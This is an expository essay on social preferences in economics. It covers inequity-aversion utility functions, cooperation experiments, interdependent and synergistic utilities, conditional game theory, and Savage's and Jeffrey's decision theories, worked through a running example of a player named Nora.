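With the Fehr–Schmidt function, Nora wants to cooperate if the other player does and to defect otherwise. If both players are like her, they are in an assurance game, and she should cooperate only if she thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do so. With the Charness–Rabin function, she cooperates whatever the other player does, because she puts some weight on the other player's money even when she has less. With either function, she cooperates with a cooperator only if b or ρ exceeds 1/3, because defecting would gain her 2 and open a gap of 6.

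Neither function contains cooperation. If both players defected and a stranger then gave them 3 each, they would end up with 5 each, and both functions would assign this the same utility as joint cooperation (leaving θ aside). A person who wanted cooperation for its own sake would prefer joint cooperation.

### Rewards and beliefs

These functions predict that people will cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays more. Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini tested this in a 2016 experiment, cited in Hashidate's *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026). They kept the other payoffs at 7, 2 and 1, as in the example above, and varied the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Hashidate reports that the share of people who cooperated rose at each step.

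| Reward for joint cooperation | Share who cooperated | Altruism needed at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.20 |

The last column follows from Hashidate's own model, in which a player's utility is her own payoff plus an altruism weight times the other's. She cooperates if this weight is at least the expected cost to her divided by the expected gain to the other player. When the reward is 5 and the other cooperates, cooperating costs her 2 and gives the other 4 more, so the weight must be at least 0.5. If the other defects, cooperating costs her 1 and gives the other 5 more, and 0.2 is enough. In general, if the reward is R and the other cooperates with probability q, the minimum weight is

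[q(7 − R) + (1 − q)] / [q(R − 1) + 5(1 − q)]

People who cared only about money would have defected in all four games, so the results count against pure selfishness in one-shot play, but they don't show what the other motive is. A warm glow from cooperating could also explain why cooperation rises with the reward, since defecting against a cooperator gains 4 when the reward is 3 but only 1 when it is 6. The rates are also a weak test of Hashidate's function. If every player thought the other was equally likely to cooperate or defect, we could fit the rates by saying that 23% of people have a weight above 0.71, 34% above 0.50, and so on, but we could fit any rising series of rates the same way. A stricter test would use those weights to predict cooperation in a new game. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the minimum weight needed to cooperate is 0.50 whatever the player believes about the other,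 so the prediction would be 34%.

Hashidate's main results concern how a player's beliefs about the other player affect the altruism she needs to cooperate. If the gain from exploiting a cooperator is larger than the loss from being exploited, she needs more altruism when she expects cooperation than when she expects defection. If the loss is larger, she needs less. In Hashidate's example of the second case, joint cooperation pays 1, joint defection 0, lone defection 2 and lone cooperation −2. A player must put a weight of at least 1/3 on the other's payoff to cooperate if she is sure the other will cooperate, but at least 1 if she is sure the other will defect. If people's weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and everyone knows this, there are two symmetric equilibria, one in which everybody expects defection and defects, and one in which everybody expects cooperation and cooperates.

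The bad equilibrium in this example is fragile, however. If everyone thought there was a 10% chance of cooperation, about 14% would cooperate, which would justify a higher estimate, and so on until everyone cooperated. Hashidate considers an opposing force. A player may distrust her estimate of other people's altruism and lean towards a more pessimistic one. If her confidence is low enough, she defects even though her original estimate was correct and would have led her to cooperate.

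Hashidate's work is theoretical and includes no new experiment. He suggests checking whether separate groups that play the same game cluster around high and low rates of cooperation. His results make the transfer test harder to interpret, since people with the same utility function may cooperate in one game and defect in another only because their expectations differ. An experimenter who doesn't measure beliefs could wrongly conclude that the utility function is at fault.

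### From one game to another

Cooperation may also come from foresight. In a theory by Andrea Gallice and Ignacio Monzón, selfish players choose one after another without knowing their place in the sequence, and each sees what a few of those just before her did. A player who has seen only cooperation may cooperate too, because she might be early in the sequence and her defection would lead those after her to defect. With five players who each see two predecessors, such cooperation is an equilibrium if defecting against a cooperator yields at most a third more than cooperating with one.

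Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) tested this with groups of five in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. They asked participants what they would do after each pattern of choices they might see, then estimated how many people fitted each type of behaviour, allowing for errors. Most were free-riders. Around 30% behaved as Gallice and Monzón predict, and smaller shares had Charness–Rabin preferences or cooperated unconditionally. So an economist who explained all the cooperation by social preferences would probably have wrongly attributed those preferences to some people who were selfish but far-sighted.

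An earlier experiment by Anwar and Georgalos used the same information in a public goods game, where people decide how much to pay into a common pool. About 25% of participants fitted the theory. Most of the rest were conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, and a small minority were free-riders. The difference in results is evidence against sorting people permanently into selfish and social types. It is weaker evidence against the payoff functions, because a fixed weight on other people's money may be large enough to produce cooperation in one game and too small in another.

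Binmore thinks that these functions have failed the transfer test. He writes that somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, but two surveys of public goods experiments found that about 90% contribute nothing once they have played repeatedly against new opponents. A utility function fitted to beginners would therefore mispredict how experienced players behave in the same game. In his view, beginners follow social norms from ordinary life, where they meet the same people again and can punish free-riders. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma of East Africa, her assistants at once called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. The Orma contributed generously, and Binmore sees no need for a special utility function to explain why.

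The decline in contributions is weaker evidence than he suggests. With the Fehr–Schmidt utilities in the earlier table, Nora cooperates only while she is more than 80% confident that her partner will too. After a few disappointments she would stop cooperating, even though her tastes hadn't changed. Some experienced free-riders may have stopped contributing for the same reason.

Fehr and Schmidt claimed to have estimated a and b from ultimatum games and then to have predicted behaviour in other games. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Binmore cites Avner Shaked's objection that the ultimatum data give only a range for each parameter, so Fehr and Schmidt must have used further information to choose values within it. If so, the predictions were not a fair test. But Hashidate cites a 2021 study by Hedegaard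 and colleagues that found people's distributional preferences were stable across games and over time. Binmore's 2006 claim that nobody had made such predictions successfully now looks too sweeping.

### When the money stays the same

If utility depends only on payoffs, people should make the same choices in two situations that offer the same payoffs. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which people's choices differed even though the payoffs were the same.

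In one of these, John List gave one person $10 and another $5, and let the first give away up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50, which made the two equal. List then let other participants also choose to take $1 from the other person. The peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. A Fehr–Schmidt player with b above 0.5 would give $2.50 in both versions, because each dollar given costs $1 and narrows the gap by $2. More generally, if people have a fixed ranking of payoffs, adding an option they reject cannot make them switch from an equal split to keeping everything. In a related experiment, some people paid $1 to avoid deciding whether to give.

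Honesty raises a similar problem. People tell the truth even when a lie would earn them more, and they choose differently between the same sums if no lie is involved. In some experiments, a lie would benefit the liar and the other person equally. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* points out that all payoff-based models predict that everyone will lie then, but some people don't.

People also cooperate at different rates in prisoner's dilemmas depending on whether the experimenter calls the game "the community game" or "the Wall Street game", and on whether the options are labeled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or just A and B. Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility must depend partly on how people describe their actions, especially in moral terms. The evidence is less firm for the effect of presenting a choice as taking instead of giving. Some studies found that this made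 people more generous, but several others did not.

Capraro and colleagues attribute all of this to utility functions that contain only money, not to expected utility theory. A function can also include acts and descriptions. But including descriptions makes the emptiness objection stronger, because there are many more descriptions than payoffs. A term for "what sounds right" is testable only if the economist finds out what sounds right before looking at the choices. Some experimenters measure this separately by asking people which action they consider morally right, and they find that changes in wording affect behaviour by changing the answer.

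An economist could also measure how much a person cares about doing the right thing, which those answers don't show, by using a task that affects nobody else. Suppose each of the ten players first sits alone at a screen and is told to wait before pressing a button. Every second of waiting costs the player money and benefits nobody, and there is no penalty for pressing early. The amount a player gives up by waiting is a rough measure of what following a rule is worth to them, and the economist has it before the joint project begins. If the players who gave up the most also contributed most often, some people who seem to care about others' money might really care about doing what they are supposed to do. If the amount players gave up was unrelated to how often they contributed, respect for rules would be a poor explanation of the contributions.

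### Weights that are not tastes

A weight on other people's payoffs need not represent a social preference. Postlewaite answers the emptiness problem by deriving social concerns from ordinary wants. He distinguishes deep preferences, which leave out other people's reactions, from reduced-form preferences, which take them into account. In a model he built with Harold Cole and George Mailath, people care only about what they and their children consume. Married couples share their consumption, and the richest men marry the richest women. Parents therefore save more than they otherwise would, so that their sons can overtake others in wealth and marry better. An observer would think they valued rank for its own sake. The same people would save less in a society where rank was inherited, because wealth would no longer improve a son's prospects.

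A derived concern of this kind is easier to refute than a taste the modeller adds directly to the utility function, because it should change when the social arrangements do. Nora's preference for Eastfield may be partly derived. Suppose its residents mend the sea wall together, and the town then hires contractors who do the job equally well at no cost to her. The part of her preference that came from needing her neighbours' help with the wall should disappear. Any part that remains might be a taste for cooperation itself.

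Pant and Yu (2025), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, apply a similar idea to firms that both cooperate and compete. Their model gives each firm a weight on its partners' payoffs. They insist that this weight measures how much the firm needs its partner to reach its own goals, not altruism. An app developer may depend heavily on the company that runs the phone's operating system, while that company hardly depends on any one app. The weights are therefore usually unequal, and one could in principle estimate them from contracts and supply chains, without data on anyone's feelings.

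This reading again risks counting a benefit twice. Suppose Nora's café buys all its bread from one baker, and whenever the baker earns 10 more, Nora sells more and earns 3 more. If her material payoff already includes those 3, adding 0.3 times the baker's extra earnings would credit her with 6. A structural weight belongs in her utility function only if her own payoff leaves out the benefit that the weight represents. A weight that represents her affection for the baker can be added in either case, because her earnings don't include her concern for him.

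Pant and Yu checked their model against a joint venture between Samsung and Sony from 2004 to 2011. One version matched the historical record on 58 of 60 points and another on 46. The versions differed in the mathematical form of the value the partners create, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weights reflect dependence or goodwill. A change in dependence would better distinguish the two. If a second bakery opened and Nora could buy equally good bread there, a structural weight on the first baker's earnings would fall towards zero, but a weight that came from affection would not.

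## Utilities that depend on other people's utilities

The Fehr–Schmidt and Charness–Rabin functions put weights on other people's money. But if Nora is fond of her friend Sam, she probably wants his life to go well by his own standards, and he may want her to do well too. Economists call utilities of this kind interdependent, because one person's utility is an argument of another's. If Nora and Sam care about each other in this way, her utility depends on his and his depends on hers, so it isn't obvious that either utility is well defined.

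Usually both do, because the circle is only a pair of simultaneous equations. Let x₁ and x₂ be the private goods that Nora and Sam have, a the weight she puts on his utility, and b the weight he puts on hers:

u₁ = x₁ + au₂ and u₂ = x₂ + bu₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = x₁ + ax₂ + abu₁. Collecting the terms in u₁ then gives

u₁ = (x₁ + ax₂)/(1 − ab) and, likewise, u₂ = (x₂ + bx₁)/(1 − ab)

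If both weights are 0.5, and Nora has 10 and Sam has 4, her utility is 16 (10 plus half of 12) and his is 12 (4 plus half of 16). Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point, because putting the numbers into the equations returns the same numbers.

We can also reach 16 and 12 in rounds. Nora and Sam start from 10 and 4, and in each round they add half of the other's latest utility to their own goods. Their utilities rise to 12 and 9, then 14.5 and 10, then 15 and 11.25, and so on. Each increase is a quarter of the one two rounds earlier, because a gain to Nora raises Sam's utility by half as much, which in turn raises hers by half of that.

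If both weights are 1, a gain to Nora comes back to her at full size through Sam. Her utility would then have to equal itself plus 14, which is impossible. If their private goods happened to sum to zero, any number would work. If both weights are 1.2, the equations have a solution again, about −34 for Nora and −36 for Sam, but giving Nora one more unit of private goods lowers both. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) discusses a similar example by the economist David Pearce, who objected that no plausible process of adjustment leads to such a solution. If Nora lost a unit, Sam would feel worse, which would make Nora feel worse still, and so on without end.

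Nonlinear equations can have several sensible solutions. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both may be 0 or both may be 1. One could read this as two people who love each other and may both be miserable or both be happy in the same material circumstances. Vásquez and Weretka (2020), in *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, study games with such contagious feelings and prove that they always have equilibria. But when there are several solutions, who has what no longer determines anybody's utility, so the alternatives that people rank would have to include their moods.

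The weights also assume a common scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the unit of each person's utility, so a weight of 0.5 on Sam's utility has meaning only once his unit is fixed relative to Nora's. But doubling all of Sam's numbers halves a and doubles b, leaving the product ab unchanged, so whether the circle has a sensible solution doesn't depend on the units.

### What the circle adds to a ranking

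Nora's solution ranks allocations of private goods exactly as x₁ + ax₂ does, because dividing by the positive number 1 − ab changes no comparison. Sam's concern for her makes her utility larger, but it doesn't affect how much of her own goods she would give up for his. With two people and linear functions, caring about a friend's utility leads to the same choices between allocations as caring about the friend's private goods at the same weight.

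With a third person the two kinds of concern separate. Suppose Sam puts a weight of 0.5 on the utility of his mother, Ruth, who cares only about herself. If Nora puts 0.5 on Sam's utility and none on Ruth's, her utility is

u₁ = [x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃]/(1 − 0.5b)

where x₃ is what Ruth has. Nora would give up a unit of her own to get Ruth more than four, although she has no direct concern for Ruth at all. Families work in the same way across time. If every parent puts a weight of 0.5 on the child's utility, a parent ends up with a weight of one eighth on the private goods of a great-grandchild.

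Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks in general when such a system gives each person a unique utility function over allocations, and analyses well-behaved systems with what mathematicians call dominant-diagonal matrices. For linear functions, let aᵢⱼ be the weight, zero or positive, that person i puts on person j's utility. The system has a dominant diagonal if one can find positive numbers d₁, …, dₙ such that, for every person i,

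dᵢ > Σ aᵢⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over everyone except i. The numbers d are just a choice of units. In words, there must be some way of scaling people's utilities so that each person's weights on all the others add up to less than 1. For Nora and Sam this reduces to ab < 1. It allows Sam to put a weight of 3 on Nora's utility, provided that hers on his is below a third.

When the condition holds, we can write every person's utility as a weighted sum of everyone's private goods, with one set of nonnegative weights. Giving anyone more goods then never makes anyone worse off, and each person has an ordinary preference ordering over allocations that doesn't refer to other people's utilities. Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many people, which covers an endless line of generations.

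The condition that ab be below 1 excludes some combinations of people. Suppose Nora and Sam each cared twice as much about the other's goods as about their own. Nora would rank outcomes by x₁ + 2x₂ and Sam by x₂ + 2x₁. Each ranking would be complete and transitive, but no system with ab below 1 produces both, so the pair cannot be derived from concern for each other's utility.

### Synergistic utility

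In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) defines a player's utility through repeated adjustment. Each player starts with a base payoff, which is the utility an outcome would have for someone who had not yet considered that it affects others. In every round, players recalculate their utilities from their own base payoffs and the other players' latest utilities. A player's final utility is the limit that these recalculated values approach.

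Jamison calls the function that players apply in each round a synergistic utility function if it meets five conditions:

- It is continuous and rises with the player's own base payoff.
- Another player's utility always pushes it in the same direction, up or down, or never affects it.
- It allows for an egoist, whose utility is simply the base payoff.
- If all its inputs are zero, so is the result.
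- The rounds settle on a limit for every set of base payoffs.

The limit is always a fixed point, but the equations can have a fixed point even when the rounds don't converge. If two players each have a base payoff of 1 and put a weight of 2 on the other's utility, each player's utility over successive rounds is 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without bound. The equations still have a solution at −1 each, which Jamison's definition excludes because it is not the limit of the rounds.

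In the linear case for two players, a player with base payoff v has utility av + bu, where u is the other's utility, a is positive and b lies between −1 and 1. Jamison applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0 if both cooperate and −6 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −9 and the defector gets 3. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own base payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 9. A player therefore cooperates if the other's base payoff counts for more than a third as much as his or her own.

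He considers three types of player. An egoist has a = 1 and b = 0, an altruist has a = b = ½, and a "Jones", who wants to do better than the neighbours, has a = ⅓ and b = −⅔. The table shows what happens if Nora is the altruist.

| Nora's partner | Partner's base payoff in Nora's ranking, relative to her own | Nora's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1 | Cooperate |
| Altruist | ½ | Cooperate |
| Jones | ⅓ | Indifferent |

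Egoists and Joneses always defect. Two altruists both cooperate, while an altruist who meets an egoist cooperates and gets exploited. If an egoist meets a Jones, both defect, but the result is no longer inefficient because the Jones benefits from the egoist's low utility. The Jones's utility is 2, whereas it would be 0 if both cooperated.

Jamison finds it surprising that cooperating with an egoist takes less altruism than cooperating with a fellow altruist. He reasons that defection hurts an altruist less, because the altruist takes some comfort in the defector's gain. But the result depends on his choice to make a and b sum to 1, which he describes as a convenience. That choice makes altruists' own base payoffs count only half as much in their utilities as egoists' do in theirs. If everyone's a were 1, Nora's ranking would give her partner's base payoff the weight b whoever the partner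 was, as in the case of Nora and Sam, and cooperating with egoists would be no easier than cooperating with altruists.

### When everyone cares about the total

Instead of caring about particular people, Nora might care about the welfare of her whole group. Suppose that each member's utility is a private payoff plus a times W, where W is total welfare, and that W is the sum of everyone's utility. Each utility now contains W, and W contains every utility. Adding up the n equations gives W = Σx + naW, so

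W = Σx/(1 − na)

For ten people and a weight of 0.05, W is twice the sum of private payoffs. At 0.1, W is undefined because it would have to equal itself plus that sum. At 0.15, W is minus twice the sum, so the group would count as worse off as its members' total private payoff rose.

A weight of one tenth looks too modest to cause trouble, but all ten people apply it to the same total, and together they return every gain at full size. In a group of a million, each person's weight would have to stay below one millionth. This seems to imply that nobody in a large society can care much about total welfare, but it doesn't. If we put the solution for W back into a member's utility, we get

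uᵢ = xᵢ + [a/(1 − na)]Σx

The figure in square brackets is the weight that the member really puts on the group's total private payoff. In a group of ten, it is 0.1 when a is 0.05, 0.9 when a is 0.09, and 9.9 when a is 0.099. Setting a to w/(1 + nw) gives any positive weight w on the total, so the limit on a does not restrict how much a member can care about the total. The limit arises because W already includes everyone's concern for W.

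One can avoid the circle by having people care about the sum of private payoffs. Ray and Vohra describe a similar proposal by Paul Samuelson, who gave each person a first-level utility that depends only on their own consumption, and a second-level utility that depends on everyone's first-level utilities. Samuelson recognized that one could add further levels but saw little point in it, because if the process converges, each person's final utility is still a function of the first-level utilities.

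Jamison warns against another kind of circularity, in which a person's utility depends on itself and includes no private payoff. If Nora's utility were the average of her own utility and Sam's, it would have to equal Sam's, whatever she received. The equation for W avoids this because it includes each person's private payoff as a separate term.

### Counting a person's good more than once

Suppose a planner wants to maximize the sum of people's utilities. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern how these go to other people. He objected that a planner who adds up both is double counting, because what a person gets then depends partly on how much others like or respect that person.

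Nora and Sam's equations show where this happens. The sum of their utilities is

[(1 + b)x₁ + (1 + a)x₂]/(1 − ab)

so the planner gives more weight to Nora's goods the more Sam cares about her. If Sam's weight is 0.5 and Nora is an egoist, the planner counts her goods at 1.5 and his at 1. Ten units given to Nora add 15 to the sum, and ten given to Sam add only 10. The planner therefore favours the egoist because someone loves her, and passes over Sam because she doesn't love him back. If he disliked her instead, with a weight of −0.5, the planner would count her goods at half.

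One could reply that nothing has been counted twice, because Nora's gain enters once as her own benefit and once as the fulfilment of Sam's wish, and these are different things with the same cause. This reply is convincing if the planner aims to satisfy preferences of every kind. It is much less convincing if the planner aims to promote people's good, since Sam may rank outcomes partly by how well Nora does even when her doing well is no advantage to him. A planner with that aim should add up only the part of each utility that represents the person's own advantage.

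Counting everyone's external preferences may not change a planner's ranking of the alternatives. When all ten people put a weight of 0.05 on W, the sum of utilities is exactly twice the sum of private payoffs. This is literally double counting, but it doubles the score of every alternative, so the ranking stays the same. External preferences distort the ranking only when people's concern for one another is uneven, as it usually is.

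The complaint is in any case about the planner's sum, not about what Nora's own utility function may contain.

### Dilemmas among altruists

Caring about W can leave the ten-person game a prisoner's dilemma, just as caring about c did. Suppose all ten players care about W with weight a = 0.05. If everybody contributes, private payoffs total 50, W is 100, and each player's utility is 5 + 5 = 10. If nobody contributes, each player's utility is 0. But a single contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 4 and raises the total by 5, and at the effective weight of 0.1 that increase adds only 0.5 to her utility, so nobody contributes. Contributing becomes worthwhile only when a exceeds 4/45, or about 0.089, which is not far below the point at which W ceases to exist.

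This may result from too little altruism, but there can also be too much. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, imagines two players, Hester and Lester, who each put a weight of 0.45 on their own satisfaction from money and 0.55 on the other's. For simplicity, each dollar gives its recipient one unit of satisfaction.

| Choices | Money (Hester, Lester) | Utilities at 0.45 and 0.55 | Utilities at equal weights |
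|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Only Lester defects | 40, 0 | 18, 22 | 20, 20 |
| Only Hester defects | 0, 40 | 22, 18 | 20, 20 |
| Both defect | 19, 19 | 19, 19 | 19, 19 |

In this game defecting is the generous act, since it moves money to the other player. Hester does better by defecting whether Lester cooperates (22 against 20) or defects (19 against 18), and the same is true for Lester. So both defect and end up with 19, when they could each have had 20 by cooperating.

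Tilley shows that a more exact kind of altruism prevents prisoner's dilemmas. Each player must give equal weight to their own satisfaction and the other's, and must value the other's satisfaction from any sum of money as highly as the other does. Both players then assign the same number to every outcome, so they can't be in a prisoner's dilemma, where the players must rank the two one-sided outcomes differently. But changing the weights from 0.50 each to 0.45 and 0.55 was enough to bring the dilemma back.

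Altruism also does not guarantee a good result. In another of Tilley's games, each player gets $9 if they make the same choice. If their choices differ, the one who cooperates gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Egoists would both cooperate and get $9 each. Tilley's altruists value matching at 9 and failing to match at 5, but they have no reason to prefer matching on one choice over the other, so they may fail to match. Tilley concludes that we should expect plenty of prisoner's dilemmas in real life, because few people are altruists of this precise kind.

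Hester and Lester care about each other's satisfaction from money, not each other's overall utility, so their utilities aren't circular. If we put the same weights into Jamison's equation, where each cares about the other's overall utility, the dilemma disappears. If Lester cooperates, Hester now gets 20 by cooperating and about 14 by defecting. If he defects, she gets about 26 by cooperating and 19 by defecting. Lester's overall utility includes his concern for Hester, so when she cares about it, she is partly caring about her own money.

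Ray and Vohra study games in which a player's utility depends only on the player's own action and the other players' overall utilities. They assume that small changes in other people's utilities have small effects, that utilities stay bounded, and that the equations relating the players' utilities have exactly one solution, even when some players' utilities are held fixed. They prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This holds whether the players love each other, hate each other, or do some of both.

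Suppose Nora and Sam like each other, and the private payoff x₁ depends only on what Nora does and x₂ only on what Sam does. Nora can raise her utility only by raising x₁, which also raises Sam's utility, and Sam can raise his only by raising x₂, which also raises Nora's. When neither can gain by changing only their own actions, both private payoffs are as high as they can be, and so are both utilities.

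Ray and Vohra also show what goes wrong when feelings are too strong. In an example they credit to Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy their own whiskey but put a weight of −2 on the other's utility. In the solution to their equations, each man's utility falls by ⅓ for every unit he drinks and rises by ⅔ for every unit the other drinks. Both abstain and get 0, although each would get ⅓ if both drank one unit. This solution is absurd in the same way as Nora and Sam's at a weight of 1.2.

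The ten-person game lies outside the theorem because a contribution pays everybody 1 directly, whatever it does to the contributor's utility. One can write a prisoner's dilemma in Ray and Vohra's form by inferring the other player's action from that player's payoff. But they prove that the resulting functions either are discontinuous or fail to give stable, unique utilities. So mutual concern that meets their conditions never creates a dilemma by itself.

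### Preferences that depend on other people's preferences

In all these models, Sam's good fortune raises Nora's utility, but the weight she puts on it is fixed in advance. People also change what they want when they learn what others want. In *Conditional Game Theory*, Stirling gives players conditional utilities, which represent how a player would rank the alternatives if certain other players most wanted certain outcomes. He calls an ordinary utility function, which has no such condition, categorical.

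In Stirling's main example, three people, here called Ada, Ben and Cleo, buy a car together. Ada chooses between a convertible and a sedan, Ben between a domestic and a foreign maker, and Cleo between red and green. Ada's preferences don't depend on anyone else's. Ben's depend on Ada's, and Cleo's depend on both Ada's and Ben's. Stirling scales each set of utilities to sum to 1.

| Car that Ada might most want | Ada's utility | Ben's utility for domestic | Ben's utility for foreign |
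|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic convertible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Foreign convertible | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Domestic sedan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Foreign sedan | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Cleo's utility for green depends on whether Ada wants a convertible or a sedan and whether Ben wants a domestic or a foreign car. It is 0.9 for a domestic convertible, 0.7 for a foreign convertible, 0.5 for a domestic sedan and 0.2 for a foreign sedan. In each case, her utility for red is 1 minus her utility for green.

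Stirling combines these numbers as if they were probabilities, multiplying along the chain of influence. To score a domestic convertible, we take the two rows in which Ada wants a convertible, multiply her utility in each by Ben's for a domestic car, and add the products, which gives 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. Multiplying by Cleo's 0.9 for green gives 0.207, the highest score of the eight possible cars. But when we add up the scores by maker, foreign cars lead by 0.51 to 0.49, so Ben on his own would choose a foreign car even though the group's best option is domestic. Stirling then applies a bargaining rule that sets a minimum level for each member and for the group, and only the green foreign convertible passes, with a score of 0.189.

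Stirling argues that utilities must combine by the rules of probability if the combination is to satisfy a few principles. One is that describing the same relationships in a different order must not change the result. But utilities, unlike probabilities, have no natural zero, which weakens the analogy. If we add 0.3 to all four of Ada's numbers and rescale them to sum to 1, we describe exactly the same preferences, including those among lotteries. Yet the best car for the group is now the green foreign convertible, at 0.200 against 0.192 for the domestic one. The group's ranking can therefore depend on the scaling, which Stirling treats as harmless.

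The method also requires a lot of information. If all three people cared about every feature of the car and about everything the others wanted, they would have to supply 584 numbers. The example needs only 20 because each person considers so few of these things.

Stirling and Tummolini, in *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*, contend that even utility functions with terms for fairness or reciprocity remain categorical, because they are complete before the players meet. That description is fair, but the conditional theory departs less from ordinary utility theory than the contrast suggests, because once Ada's preferences are known, Ben has an ordinary ranking that an ordinary utility function can represent. The conditional theory adds an account of how he came to have that ranking.

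Stirling's account needs at least one person with a categorical utility. He guarantees this by assuming that influence never runs in a circle, and he admits that the assumption makes the theory less general. Suppose Ada's favourite maker depended on Ben's and his on hers. If each wanted whatever the other wanted, they could settle on domestic or on foreign, and their preferences would not determine which. If Ben wanted to match Ada while she wanted to differ from him, no pair of preferences would be consistent. Circles of preferences can have several solutions or none, just as circles of utilities can.

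Even so, mutual influence is common. Stirling and Tummolini give the example of two people who approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Each person's preference depends on the other's. Stirling and Tummolini model the situation from each person's side in turn, treating the other's preferences as already settled.

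## Outcomes that contain choices and beliefs

In the ten-person game, the level of cooperation is a count of the players' choices, including Nora's. An income is separate from the decision that earns it, but "all ten contributed" includes the decision Nora was trying to make. If outcomes are what choices lead to, a level of cooperation doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that can be an outcome.

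### Acts and outcomes in Savage's theory

In 1954 Leonard Savage published what became the standard theory of choice for people who are not given probabilities. It distinguishes states of the world, which the person can't control, from outcomes, which are what she cares about, and acts, which are rules that assign an outcome to each state. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, presents the theory as a table with a row for each act, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell. Nora's decision fits such a table, with one row for contributing, one for holding back, and a column for each number of other people who might contribute, from zero to nine.

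Savage derived a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among acts, which required many more rows than two. He assumed that she could rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The ten-person game has twenty outcomes, since Nora may or may not contribute alongside any number of others from none to nine. There are about ten trillion ways to assign twenty outcomes to ten states, and Nora can choose only two of them. The rest include "constant acts", which produce the same outcome in every state, so one of them produces "all ten contributed" even when nobody else contributes. Other assignments make "all ten contributed" the outcome of Nora's holding back.

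Broome points out that theories of this kind often require gambles that are causally impossible. For example, a person may have to imagine that tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss, which she can at least do. The level of cooperation is a harder problem for Savage's theory, because Nora can't imagine a world in which all ten contributed and she didn't, since that description contradicts itself.

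The problem is in the derivation, and there are ways to repair it. In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu call the assumption of constant acts highly problematic and note that Savage did not list it among his postulates. They propose letting utilities depend on context instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* calls the broader assumption about assignments the Rectangular Field Assumption and reports that one can obtain a similar result without it by adding extra structure.

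Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, avoids the problem. Nora's preferences concern propositions, such as "I contribute and so do the other nine", and the theory does not divide these into acts and outcomes. Her ranking excludes the contradictory proposition. The utility of "I contribute" is the average utility of the ways it might be true, weighted by how likely each is if she contributes.

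That last condition is open to an objection. Suppose Nora thinks people tend to act alike, so she expects eight others to contribute if she does and only two if she doesn't. Counting only money, "I contribute" is then worth 8 + 1 − 5 = 4 and "I hold back" is worth 2, although contributing still causes her to lose 4. Supporters of causal decision theory, who judge an act by what it causes, object that she would be wrong to follow Jeffrey's theory here. Broome replies that even if they are right about decisions, the theory remains sound as an account of how people value things. That is enough for Nora's case, because the question was whether she could value a level of cooperation that includes her own choice.

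### Separating money from cooperation

We also can't tell from Nora's choices in the game how much money she would give up for more cooperation, because her own act and the level of cooperation together determine how much money she gets. For example, no outcome combines full cooperation with a payoff of 9 for her.

Suppose that Nora's β is 30, as before, and that Omar, another player, cares nothing for the level of cooperation but gets a warm glow worth 3.75 from contributing. Let k be the number of contributors, and let a be 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who doesn't, so that a player's money is k − 5a. Their utilities are

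Nora: (k − 5a) + 3k = 4k − 5a

Omar: (k − 5a) + 3.75a = k − 1.25a

Nora's utility is four times Omar's, so they rank all twenty outcomes, and all lotteries among them, the same way. No choice confined to this game could reveal that Nora cares a great deal about the other players' conduct and Omar cares only about his own.

An outside payment would reveal it. Suppose an experimenter offers each of them 2 if one of the other contributors stays out. Omar would lose 1 and gain 2, so he accepts. Nora would also lose 1, plus a tenth of the cooperation, and that tenth is worth 3 to her, so she refuses. The three towns served the same purpose earlier, because income there varied separately from residents' behaviour. Payments can mislead, however, because Nora may refuse the 2 whatever her β is if she thinks it shabby to sell a neighbour's cooperation.

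Nora's utility function is well defined even without payments. Game theorists attach payoffs directly to strategy profiles, and the ten-person game has 1,024 of these, since each person has two choices. Nora may assign any number to each. To check whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, we compare it with the profile in which she alone acts differently, and both can occur. Lotteries over profiles are also possible without contradiction, since a mediator could draw a profile at random and tell everyone what to do. Nora can therefore have a number for full cooperation, though we may not be able to divide it into a part for money and a part for cooperation.

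### Comprehensive outcomes

The shabby sale illustrates a more general concern with how results come about. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that a person's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. He distinguished a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how it came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she would not race the other guests to it, even though the culmination outcome would be the same.

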